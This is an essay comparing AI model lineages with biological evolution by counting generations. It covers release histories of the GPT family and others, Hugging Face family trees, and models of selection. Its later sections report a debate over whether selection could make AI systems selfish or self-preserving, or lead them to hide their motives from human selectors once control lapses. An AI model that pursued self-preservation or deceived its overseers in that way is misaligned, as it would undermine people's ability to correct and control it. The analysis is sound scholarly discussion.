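# Counting generations instead of years when AI is compared with biological evolution

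## Generations, cumulative selection and major evolutionary transitions

Evolution by natural selection is change in the inherited traits of a population over successive generations that occurs because some variants leave more offspring than others. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often apply the word "evolution" to AI models, and the rapid pace of releases encourages the comparison. OpenAI published its first GPT language model in June 2018. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 the company announced that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had produced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, one of the best-known questions in mathematics. OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents working at once reached it in about 88 hours, then spent another 17 hours putting it into a form that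 the proof checker Lean could verify.

Selection acts through reproduction, so the number of generations may matter more than the number of years. Eight and a half years of AI development look like very rapid evolution, but AI is still young when measured in generations. A frontier model family, meaning one developer's line of most capable models, has had perhaps one or two dozen generations since 2018.

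A *generation* is one round of reproduction, from parent to offspring, and *generation time* is the average time between when parents reproduce and when their offspring do. The nearest equivalent in AI, though inexact, is one cycle of training and deployment, in which a developer trains a model, releases it, and uses the experience to build a successor. A *lineage* is a line of descent in which each member inherits something from the one before it. Successive models from one developer form a lineage, but the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI developers share improvements across lineages, so the lines of descent tangle much more than they do in animals.

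### How selection accumulates

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that cause the difference. None of these conditions involves DNA or calendar time. If one individual in a thousand carries a variant that gives it 10% more descendants per generation than the rest, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation and goes from 1:999 to 1:1 in about 72 generations. That takes about a day if a generation lasts 20 minutes, and more than 1,400 years if it lasts 20 years.

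The spread of one variant is a single step. *Cumulative selection* is selection repeated over many generations, each starting from what the last one kept, and evolution needs it to build anything complicated. Richard Dawkins illustrated the difference in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a small computer program whose target was a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel". The line has 28 characters, counting spaces, and the program's alphabet had 27 symbols, so there are 27²⁸, or about 10⁴⁰, possible strings of that length. A machine that had drawn ten million random strings a second since the beginning of the universe, starting afresh after each failure, would have tried fewer than one in 10¹⁵ of them.

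Dawkins's program also began with a random string. It copied the string repeatedly with occasional errors, picked the copy that most resembled the target, however slightly, and bred the next generation from it. In one run it reached the full line in 43 generations. Even with a thousand copies per generation, it would have examined only 43,000 strings. It needs so few because a letter that is right in one generation will probably still be right in the next, which means the program never has to get all 28 right at once.

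The weasel run shows that a few dozen generations are not always too few. With a fixed target, a smooth path towards it and strict selection, 43 were enough. But the program models breeding, and it is a poor model of nature, as Dawkins himself said, because natural selection has no distant target and favours only what helps survival and reproduction now.

Selective breeding is a closer match for AI as it stands than natural selection is. Boudry and Friederich observe that humans decide which AI systems get built, approved and released, and that GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with slight variations. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry uses a distinction between *breeder scenarios*, in which humans control reproduction and set the criteria, and *ecosystem scenarios*, in which selection arises without their control. *A mathematical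 theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a breeder scenario in which humans control the fitness function, which sets how much each lineage multiplies, while the programs determine what their descendants are like.

The distinction comes from the virologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry, who are more worried than Boudry that ecosystem scenarios are close. When Boudry called their estimate overstated, they appealed in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventive measures. Both sides accept that selection can act on AI, but they disagree about who will do the selecting.

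### Major transitions

Cumulative selection mostly adjusts existing kinds of organism, producing a longer tooth or a faster-growing cell, but a few episodes changed what counts as an organism. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmary and Maynard Smith (1995) observed that evolutionary theory does not require lineages to become more complex with time, and that no evidence shows they generally do. To explain why animals and plants are nevertheless more complex than single-celled organisms, they proposed that complexity increased through a series of major transitions in how living things store and transmit information.

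They also gave a second criterion, which *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* quotes. Units that could replicate independently before a transition "can only replicate as parts of a larger unit" after it. Critics said the original list of eight transitions lacked a common thread. Its last entry, the change from primate societies to human societies with language, fails the second criterion because people did not merge into a larger individual. Later biologists built on that criterion, and *major transition* now usually has the narrower meaning of an evolutionary change in which formerly independent units come to reproduce as parts of a larger individual.

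Two examples meet the definition with little dispute. The first is the eukaryotic cell, which has a nucleus and makes up all animals, plants and fungi. It most likely began as a union of an archaeon and a bacterium, two kinds of simple microbe that had each lived and reproduced alone. The second is multicellular life, which began when eukaryotic cells formed lasting groups. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* follows the biologist David Queller in calling the first union egalitarian, because the partners were unrelated, and the second fraternal, because the cells were kin.

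Such a change also alters what a generation is. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* describes fitness as passing from the parts to the whole, so that natural selection no longer acts on the parts individually. The cells of a human body still divide, often within days, but the body reproduces only after decades. Anyone who counts generations across a transition therefore has to say whether they are counting *member generations*, in which the parts reproduce, or *collective generations*, in which the whole group reproduces.

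The term is already used more loosely in arguments about AI. In a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which evolvable AI "will replace or at least dominate humans". Either outcome would be grave, but neither would be a major transition under the narrower definition, because one lineage displacing another does not create a larger individual. For AI agents to undergo the kind of transition that produced animals, agents that once reproduced separately would have to start reproducing only as parts of a larger unit.

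### Two clocks for evolution

Biologists measure the speed of evolution with two units, and both go back to a 1949 paper by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. One uses the calendar. A *darwin* is a change in a trait by a factor of *e* (about 2.718) per million years, or equivalently a change of one in the trait's natural logarithm:

rate in darwins = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / millions of years

Because the measure uses a logarithm, a 5% increase counts the same in a shrew as in a whale. Memorial University's *Quantification of evolutionary change* applies the formula to the human genus, whose braincase grew from 850 to 1,330 cubic centimetres in about a million years. The natural logarithm of 1,330/850 is 0.448, which gives a rate of about 0.45 darwins. At 20 years per generation, a million years is 50,000 generations, so the braincase grew by an average of only about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre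 per generation.

Haldane himself had doubts about the calendar. Gingerich (2001), in *Rates of evolution on the time scale of the evolutionary process*, quotes his remark that, if evolution depends on selection, the generation "seems the more suitable unit of time". Haldane also saw a case for measuring change against the variation within a population, because that variation is the raw material on which selection works. Gingerich combined the two ideas in a unit that he named the *haldane*, a change of one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely individuals spread around their average) per generation:

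rate in haldanes = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / (standard deviation of ln x × number of generations)

Gingerich's worked example is human height. Between his own generation and that of his students, average height rose by about a centimetre. On a logarithmic scale, it rose from 5.140 to 5.145, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Dividing the rise of 0.005 by 0.05 gives a rate of 0.1 haldanes over one generation. Gingerich does not insist that the change was evolution, since better nutrition might explain it, but he argues that it was not too fast to be evolution.

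If the same centimetre took 25 years, the rate is 200 darwins. The rate for Haldane's fossil horses was about 0.04, which is 5,000 times lower. Rates measured over different intervals are not directly comparable, so this gap does not mean that students evolve faster than horses. Gingerich uses three simulated populations to show why. All three change by 0.1 standard deviations in every generation, so nobody could tell them apart over a single generation. In one population the change always goes the same way, and after 64 generations it has moved 6.4 standard deviations. In another the direction reverses every generation, so the population ends up where it started. In the third the direction is random, and the population usually ends less than one standard deviation from its starting point.

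Real lineages look most like a population whose direction of change keeps reversing. Fossil studies spanning a hundred to a million generations give rates between a hundredth and a millionth of a haldane, yet Gingerich infers from the same data that change in a single generation is typically about 0.2 haldanes or more. He estimates that mammals, drifting at random at 0.1 haldanes, could have filled the range of sizes from shrew to blue whale in about 65,000 generations, far fewer than the roughly ten million they have had since the modern orders appeared.

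Evolution by selection happens over generations, but a count of generations gives only the number of opportunities for selection. How much change accumulates depends on whether selection keeps acting in the same direction. Lo and Zhao, who expect AI to adapt far faster than organisms do, also measure adaptation time in generations, counting how many a population needs to recover most of the growth it lost when its environment changed.

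### Eight and a half years on both clocks

June 2018 to December 2026 is 8.5 years, or about 3,100 days. That is a third of a human generation, which lasts about 25 years, but it can be a great many generations for bacteria. The best-known measure of how many comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began on 24 February 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

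The procedure has hardly changed since. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the bacteria multiply until the food runs out (Fox and Lenski 2015, *From Here to Eternity*). To grow back a hundredfold they must double log₂(100) times, so the dilution fixes the number of generations at about 6.64 a day, as *A Comparison of Methods to Measure Fitness in Escherichia coli* explains. A different dilution would give a different number of generations per day. *Effects of periodic bottlenecks on the dynamics of adaptive evolution* reports an experiment that kept the 24-hour cycle and varied only the share of bacteria carried over. Extended to 8.5 years, its four treatments would compare as follows.

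| Daily dilution | Generations per day | Generations in 8.5 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 1 | 3,100 |
| 8-fold | 3 | 9,300 |
| 100-fold (Lenski's) | 6.6 | about 20,600 |
| 1,000-fold | 10 | about 31,000 |

The same bacterium in the same medium could thus pass through 3,000 or 30,000 generations over the same years, depending on the dilution. At Lenski's dilution, it would pass through roughly 20,000 generations, which would take humans half a million years at 25 years per generation.

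That count assumes a culture that never stops, but the Long-Term Evolution Experiment has stopped several times, for laboratory moves and the pandemic. Without those pauses, it would have reached about 91,000 generations by 10 September 2025. The experiment's *LTEE Updates* (2025) put the count on that day at 82,000. A run of 20,000 generations also does not guarantee any particular novelty. The experiment's most famous one, the ability to feed on citrate, appeared in 2003 after about 31,000 generations. It appeared in only one of the flasks, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

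AI went through one or two dozen generations in the same 8.5 years, which is much closer to the number for mammals than for bacteria. Gingerich puts the generation time of an average living mammal at about a year, which gives eight or nine generations over that period.

Writers disagree about what follows from so small a number. Some think it is too small for Darwinian selection to have built much. Boudry and Friederich, for example, argue that deceptive AI could count as a product of natural selection only if the trait built up over many generations of systems. Others reply that one AI generation achieves as much as many biological ones, because AI can inherit what its predecessors learned and improve by design, an argument that Lo and Zhao trace to a 1991 essay by Farmer and Belin. A third view is that the generations to count are the rounds of variation and selection inside training and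 automated search, not model releases. Choosing between these views requires knowing how much selection a single generation can deliver, how many generations past transitions needed, and whether groups of AI agents reproduce as groups.

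## How many generations frontier AI models have had

The number of AI generations depends on what counts as a new model, and names are an unreliable guide. OpenAI sometimes gives an old model a new name. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the o3-pro model of June 2025 uses the same underlying model as o3 and only spends longer on each answer. OpenAI also sometimes changes a model without renaming it, as in October 2025, when it trained GPT-5 Instant to better recognise signs of distress in users.

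### The GPT line under three rules

The strictest way to count generations in OpenAI's GPT family is to count only the whole-number versions, from GPT-1 to GPT-6. Another way is to count new *pretraining* runs. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model starts from random *weights* (the numbers that training adjusts) and learns to predict text using an enormous collection of it. The loosest way is to count every named release.

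The table below counts each date on which OpenAI released one or more models under new names as one launch. It leaves out updates under an old name and models like o3-pro. It includes the "o" models, which specialised in step-by-step reasoning, because GPT-5 replaced several of them, as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* reports. "Unknown" means OpenAI has not disclosed whether the model began with a fresh pretraining run.

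| First launch | Version | Major version | New pretraining run | Later launches of the same version | Launches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 Jun 2018 | GPT-1 | 1 | Yes | | 1 |
| 14 Feb 2019 | GPT-2 | 2 | Yes | | 1 |
| 28 May 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 | Yes | | 1 |
| 30 Nov 2022 | GPT-3.5 | | Unclear; usually described as a fine-tuned GPT-3 | | 1 |
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 | Yes | Turbo (Nov 2023) | 2 |
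| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | | Yes | mini (Jul 2024) | 2 |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1 | | Unknown | | 1 |
| 31 Jan 2025 | o3-mini | | Unknown | o3 and o4-mini (Apr 2025) | 2 |
| 27 Feb 2025 | GPT-4.5 | | Yes | | 1 |
| 14 Apr 2025 | GPT-4.1 | | Unknown | | 1 |
| 5 Aug 2025 | gpt-oss | | Yes | | 1 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 5 | Unknown | Codex (Sep 2025), Codex-Mini (Nov 2025) | 3 |
| 12 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 | | Unknown | Codex-Max (Nov 2025) | 2 |
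| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | | Unknown | Codex (Dec 2025) | 2 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | | Unknown | Instant (Mar 2026) | 2 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | | Unknown | mini and nano (Mar 2026), Cyber (2026) | 3 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | Unknown | Instant, Rosalind (both 2026) | 3 |
| 9 Jul 2026 | GPT-5.6 | | Unknown | | 1 |
| 3 Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 6 | Probably | Sol (Sep 2026), Rosalind (Oct 2026), Cyber (Nov 2026) | 4 |
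| 29 Sep 2026 | GPT-6.1 | | Unknown | Terra (Oct 2026) | 2 |
| 17 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | | Unknown | | 1 |

Counted by major version, the GPT family has had six models and five rounds of reproduction, since GPT-1 had no parent in the family. Seven models had their own pretraining run, although one of them, gpt-oss, is a side branch that OpenAI published for others to adapt. GPT-6 Astra is probably the eighth, because OpenAI credits years of research and large investments in pretraining, among other things, in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The true number may be several higher.

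The loosest rule gives at least 37 launches, but that does not mean 36 generations. OpenAI released GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, on 30 October 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Six days later, OpenAI's *Changelog* listed GPT-6 Cyber, a model for investigating software vulnerabilities. These two are almost certainly siblings, both adapted from GPT-6. Counting launches therefore gives the number of offspring in a family, which can be far larger than the number of generations.

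The usual figure of one or two dozen generations comes from counting version numbers. Without the "o" models and gpt-oss, the table has 18 versions, or 17 steps. This count assumes that each version descends from the one before, which OpenAI has not confirmed. GPT-4.1, for instance, came out after GPT-4.5.

### How the interval between releases has changed

Whether AI generations are getting shorter also depends on the counting rule. The gaps between major GPT versions were about 8, 15, 34, 29 and 13 months, averaging 20. The latest gap is shorter than the previous three but longer than the first. Gaps depend on release decisions as well as training speed. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

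Version numbers show a much clearer acceleration. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, a new version appeared every 11 months on average. From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, the average was seven and a half weeks. Launches also rose from 1 in 2022 to 3 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 16 so far in 2026. Some of the acceleration is real, since the newer models can do much that the older ones could not, but some of it reflects a decision to release smaller changes more often. In *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI announced some updates that only made responses easier to read or less prone to teasing phrases. If a company gave each of those updates a version number, its models would seem to evolve faster even though its work had not changed.

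The other two leading families are younger. Anthropic documented its first Claude model in December 2021 and opened it to the public in March 2023. By the end of September 2026, Claude had gone through five major versions and 15 version numbers. Google's Gemini, which began in December 2023, had gone through four major versions and 11 version numbers. Google's earlier flagships, PaLM and PaLM 2, would add two more if Gemini counts as their descendant.

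All three companies now release new versions at a similar pace. The most recent major version took about 13 months at OpenAI and Anthropic and 10 at Google, and each company has lately issued a new version number about every two months. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), however, describes OpenAI as having fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. This discrepancy may be due to how much each release changed, which version numbers do not measure.

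### What one model inherits from another

A better test of inheritance than resemblance is whether the newer model would have turned out differently if the older one had been different. Successive models can be alike for reasons other than descent, so resemblance alone doesn't make them a lineage.

Continued training meets this test most clearly, because the developer copies all the parent's weights and trains from there. DeepSeek made its V3.1 model in August 2025 by taking V3, which had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and training it on another 839 billion. About 95% of the text used to train V3.1 was therefore inherited from V3's training. The parent can also belong to another company. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

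When a developer begins a new pretraining run, the weights start as random numbers and contain nothing the old model learned. The new model can still inherit what shows up in the old model's outputs through *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Stanford University's Alpaca, from 2023, inherited its weights from Meta's LLaMA and its manner of following instructions from 52,000 demonstrations that an OpenAI model had generated.

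Architecture (the layout of the network) and training code usually carry over as well, with changes. GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of GPT-1, with about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data. This also counts as inheritance, but engineers are copying a recipe and choosing which parts to change. They can also merge recipes, as with GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI describes as its first model to combine the training methods of its Codex and GPT-5 lines.

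Training data is the weakest case of inheritance between models. Frontier developers train on much of the same public text, which makes models alike across companies as well as within each family. The text is more like a shared environment, such as a town where unrelated children grow up speaking the same language. The exception is data that an earlier model wrote, filtered or graded, which works like distillation.

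OpenAI has described an unintended trait that persisted across its models. Starting with GPT-5.1, they tended to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures, and the habit was obvious by the time the company tested GPT-5.5 for coding. OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training had rewarded answers containing creature words. Later training spread the habit beyond that personality. This is only one case, but it suggests that heredity in the GPT line extends to small quirks nobody designed.

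Under a stricter definition of inheritance that counts only weights, every new pretraining run starts a new lineage, and the GPT line is at least seven short lineages instead of one long one. A count of 17 generations holds only if recipes and distilled outputs also count as inheritance.

### The training–deployment cycle as a unit

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, define an AI generation as one training–deployment cycle, regardless of model names. The individual in their model is an *AI instance*, a fixed amount of computing power enough to run one copy of a reference model. Instances that share a heritable policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. An instance's offspring are the instances carried into the next cycle. Its revenue and the attention it attracts help finance them. A lineage therefore reproduces well if it runs on more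 computing power in the next cycle than in this one, whether or not the number of distinct models has grown.

Lo and Zhao estimate that a cycle lasts three months to a year. By that estimate, a human generation of 25 to 30 years spans from 25 AI generations (25 years of yearly cycles) to 120 (30 years of quarterly ones). At the same rates, there would have been 8 to 34 AI generations since June 2018.

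The 17 steps between GPT version numbers fall within that range, but the other ways of counting fit less well. At the 20-month average for major versions, a human generation would span only 15 to 18 AI generations. At the pace of version numbers since GPT-5, it would span about 175 to 210. Anyone using the conversion should check which kind of release it refers to, because the answer can differ more than tenfold.

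The choice of unit can also change a theoretical result. In Lo and Zhao's model, each generation has a probability *p* of a shock, such as a failure in shared infrastructure, that hits all instances of a lineage at once. An instance can spend a fraction *c* of its resources on helping humans, who then tend to restore the helpful instances after a shock. If restoration is the only reward, natural selection favours helping in at most this share of cases:

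largest share of helpful behaviour = *p* / *c*

Lo and Zhao warn that this bound depends on the definition of an AI generation, because *p* and *c* are both amounts per cycle. If the chance of a shock is 2% per cycle and the cost of helping is 10%, the bound is 20%. If four of those cycles are counted as one generation, the AI systems are the same, but the chance of at least one shock per generation is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. If helping still costs 10% of resources over the longer period, the bound rises to 78%. If the cost compounds over the four cycles, it becomes 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, and the bound is 23%.

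Lo and Zhao simulated selection over 100,000 AI generations to check one formula. At their estimate of one to four generations a year, that many would take 25,000 to 100,000 years.

### Few lineages and many copies

A comparison with biological evolution should consider population size as well as the number of generations, since selection acts on a population. About 30 developers released large language models in 2026, but only a handful compete at the frontier. Some of the 30 do not have a separate lineage. Cognition AI, for example, trained its coding model SWE-1.7 from a version of Moonshot's Kimi, and Cursor had earlier done the same for Composer.

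Each frontier lineage has had few generations but an enormous number of identical copies. OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents are one example, and a popular chatbot may well need far more. Because the copies are identical, a million of them should not be counted as a million organisms, each a separate experiment.

But selection needs heritable differences, and copies with the same weights have none. They differ only in the tasks they receive and in the randomness of how they generate text. If one copy does better than the rest, it has nothing to pass on that the others lack.

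In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a new snapshot of its o4-mini model and withdrew it in less than a week, saying its automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The company had tested and rejected one variant, regardless of how many conversations the snapshot had held.

Copies also fail together when they share a flaw. If a shock had a 2% chance of destroying each of ten copies independently, the chance of losing all ten would be 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 10¹⁷. If all ten shared the flaw that the shock exposes, the chance would be 2%, and it would still be 2% for a million copies.

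Most real cases lie somewhere in between. When any two of *n* trials have a correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as the average of this many independent trials:

equivalent number of independent trials = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

A million trials with a correlation of only 0.1 count as about ten independent trials, or as just one if the correlation is 1. Population geneticists make a related correction when they calculate effective population size.

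However, identical copies can behave differently. In Lo and Zhao's model, each instance decides independently whether to help humans. This protects the lineage, because some instances will have earned restoration when a shock comes. The instances inherit the probability of helping, so their different choices do not add to the heritable variation. Having many copies also helps with solving problems, since 10,000 agents can try 10,000 approaches to a proof, but the successful approach improves the next model only if a developer trains on it.

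### The family trees of open models

There is much more heritable variation among open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to copy and modify. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. Uploaders can record which model they started from, and the researchers used these records to reconstruct family trees.

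One tree begins with a Granite language model from IBM and has 147 members across five generations. The original had 18 children. Five were *fine-tunes*, which are models given further training, and the rest were *quantizations*, which are compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, which means many of the tree's members have no descendants.

Laufer and colleagues also found that sibling models were on average more alike than parent and child. If mutations were random, two siblings should differ more from each other than either does from the parent, because each has accumulated its own changes. Their similarity means that fine-tuning tends to change all of a parent's offspring in the same direction. For instance, models that supported many languages tended to have offspring that listed only English.

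The comparison used descriptive records, such as a model's licence, languages and intended task, not the models' weights. Some of the similarity between siblings could arise because the software developers use to produce them often writes these descriptions automatically. The finding is good evidence that developers change these labels in consistent directions, but weaker evidence about how the models' abilities change.

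Most of the family trees are wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent. About 21% of the fine-tuned models (40,922) also had a recorded grandparent, and just under 6% (10,965) had a recorded great-grandparent. The real trees are probably somewhat deeper, because uploaders do not always name the parent.

A few branches nevertheless reach nearly 40 generations, more than twice the 17 steps of the GPT line, within the few years that Hugging Face has hosted models. These chains can include compressed copies and small add-ons as well as fine-tunes, and a single developer can lengthen one by repeatedly modifying their own last upload. The deepest lineages in AI may therefore be those that change least per generation.

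## The case that AI has had too few generations

The GPT line has gone through about 17 steps since 2018, and even the longest lineages among open models reach only about 40. Many animals have traits that serve their own survival and reproduction, such as self-preservation, competition for resources and deception of rivals. Selection built these complex adaptations by accumulating small improvements over a very large number of generations. AI lineages have had only a few dozen steps in which to accumulate anything similar, so there is little reason to expect that selection has already given AI systems such traits.

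A major transition would need even more generations, because it builds on adaptations of this kind. Animal cells, for example, have elaborate controls on when they can divide. Before AI agents could become parts of a larger individual, they would have to be able to reproduce on their own, and then something would have to restrain that ability for the benefit of the group.

### Blind selection and domestication

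The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks reached the opposite conclusion in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, since AI systems differ, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy some features more than others. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so he expected it to make advanced AI selfish too. This could happen quickly because AI generations are short.

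Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are only minimum requirements, which very different processes can meet. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian spaces*, a framework for comparing evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully offspring copy their parents, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics instead of luck. Some populations differ greatly from the textbook case. Empires grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses reproduce without mutating.

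AI development also differs from the textbook case of evolution. Evolution usually proceeds through small variations, while engineers can replace a whole design at once. It is unclear whether most of the variation in AI will come from copying errors, as it does in DNA, or from deliberate changes.

Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the influence of intelligent designers, who can predict which changes will help and choose which systems to keep. The choice matters more, because even if all the variation were random, the designers would still decide which traits survived.

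Animal breeding works the same way. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Many regard house cats as only partly domesticated because most cats choose their own mates. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience, and have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. These dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet Lewontin's conditions, but selection has made them less aggressive.

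Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of switching definitions. He uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI is subject to it, but his prediction that AI will be selfish relies on a narrower one, in which nobody does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich don't claim that domestication makes AI safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

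This half of the case does not depend on the number of generations. If humans control AI's reproduction, further generations should give AI more of whatever traits they select for, and selfishness will increase only if they favour it, knowingly or not. Human control also makes the relevant count much smaller than 17. OpenAI chose what to build and release at every step of the GPT line, so the line has had roughly zero generations of *blind selection*, in which no intelligent agent sets the criteria.

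One objection is that a selfish AI that understands how humans select AIs might hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, which is what selection was supposed to explain. For natural selection to be responsible, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever noticing and selecting effectively against it. A short lineage makes this less likely, because a trait that goes from absent to dangerous in 17 steps has to grow more at each step, which probably makes the change easier to notice.

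### Thousands or millions of generations

Boudry put rough numbers on the argument in 2026. *Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, had warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge from current trends. Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a desire for self-preservation must either be programmed directly or "arise from thousands of generations of blind selection". Boudry's later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that evolution in the wild could produce systems with drives of their own, but "after millions of rounds of selection and reproduction".

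Boudry's main example is SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Müller and colleagues had asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had been under selection in bats and other animals for hundreds of millions of years, while humans have always controlled AI's reproduction. He added that even if the virus escaped from a laboratory, it was only a few mutations away from one that had survived millions of generations in the wild.

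"Millions" is probably a large underestimate. At just one generation a day, a hundred million years would contain 36.5 billion generations. But the lineage may have needed far fewer generations than it had. Boudry does not derive either figure for AI, and the two differ by a factor of about a thousand, so they are better read as a judgement that the number is very large.

The table uses two figures, 3,000 generations and one million. Laboratory yeast evolved large multicellular clusters in roughly 3,000 generations, and current AI lineages have had far fewer than that.

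| Time per AI generation | 3,000 generations | 1 million generations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One year | 3,000 years | 1 million years |
| Three months | 750 years | 250,000 years |
| Seven and a half weeks (average for GPT version numbers since GPT-5) | about 430 years | about 144,000 years |

Faster releases would not close the gap soon. If developers cut the current interval between GPT versions to a tenth, 3,000 generations would still take about 43 years. To fit them into ten years, a developer would need to train and deploy a new generation about every 29 hours. A million generations in ten years would require a new one about every five minutes.

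### How long selection takes in a model of AI lineages

Lo and Zhao offer a more formal estimate. In their model, each type of AI helps humans in a fixed share of cases and passes that share on to its offspring. Suppose the type that selection favours starts out rarer than a rival. The average number of AI generations before it catches up is then at least

ln(1/z₀) / (I* − I)

Here, z₀ is the favoured type's starting numbers divided by the rival's. If the favoured type starts with a thousandth of the rival's numbers, z₀ is 0.001, and ln(1/z₀), the gap on a logarithmic scale, is 6.9. I* is the favoured type's growth rate, meaning the average change in the logarithm of its numbers per AI generation, and I is the rival's growth rate. The difference, I* − I, is the *growth advantage*, or how much the gap shrinks in an average generation. The formula gives a minimum because the favoured type may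 overtake the rival in the last generation instead of drawing exactly level.

In the earlier example, a variant that multiplied 10% faster than its rival took 72 generations to close a thousandfold gap. At three months per generation, that would take 18 years. A variant that multiplied only 1% faster would need about 690 generations, or more than 170 years. To catch up within the 17 steps of the GPT line, a variant would have to multiply at least 1.5 times as fast as its rival.

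Over so few generations, chance can easily hide a small advantage. In the model, shocks that strike a whole lineage hit some types harder than others. Over 100 generations, the effect of a steady advantage grows a hundredfold while the typical effect of chance grows only about tenfold, so chance matters less as generations pass.

Lo and Zhao also simulated what happens when humans stop controlling AI reproduction. They started with equal numbers of 101 types of AI, ranging from never helping humans to always helping them. For 40 AI generations, humans rewarded AIs that helped and cut the offspring of those that didn't by 30%. The rewards and penalties then stopped. Lo and Zhao ran three versions of the model with 500 random sequences of shocks. In the long run, selection favoured helping in 48%, 20% or 38% of runs, depending on the version.

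The AI population changed slowly. In every version, it still helped in at least 87% of cases on average over the first 50 AI generations without control, which Lo and Zhao count here as one human generation. The median time to come within five percentage points of the favoured level ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. At three months per AI generation, that is 150 to 550 years.

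Part of the reason is that the growth advantage shrinks as a population nears the favoured behaviour. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, a shock has a 5% chance of striking in each generation, helping uses 10% of an AI's resources, and selection favours helping in half of all cases. If the favoured type starts with a tenth of a rival's numbers, then by the formula it needs at least 138 generations on average to catch up with a rival that always helps. If the rival helps in 55% of cases, the favoured type needs about 9,300 generations, because the two types grow at almost the same rate.

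These numbers depend on the strong assumptions that each AI instance lives for one generation and reproduces without a partner, that shocks in different generations are independent, and that the human response stays the same once control ends. Lo and Zhao chose the parameter values for illustration and describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts". They also note that in reality human organisations do much of the selecting, which could change the results.

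The assumption that most affects the number of generations is that all 101 types exist from the start and no new ones appear. The simulation therefore measures how long selection takes to sort existing variants. A complex adaptation needs a series of new variants, each of which must arise and spread, so blind selection would probably take longer to produce one. A developer could skip this process by changing the model's behaviour directly.

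Selection can also be much faster under other conditions in the same model. Suppose humans help all AI systems equally, helping humans uses 5% of an AI's resources, and shocks are rare. The ratio of always-helpful to never-helpful AI then falls to about 42% of its starting value after 17 AI generations and about 7.7% (0.95⁵⁰) after 50. If the two types began in equal numbers, the always-helpful type would fall from half of their combined number to less than a third after 17 generations.

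A few dozen generations can be enough for selection to change how common existing behaviours are. The case that AI has had too few generations is much stronger for complex traits that selection would have to build from scratch.

### Self-serving behaviour without blind selection

AI systems can also acquire behaviour from their training data, from the rewards used in training, or from deliberate design. None of these requires thousands of generations of models.

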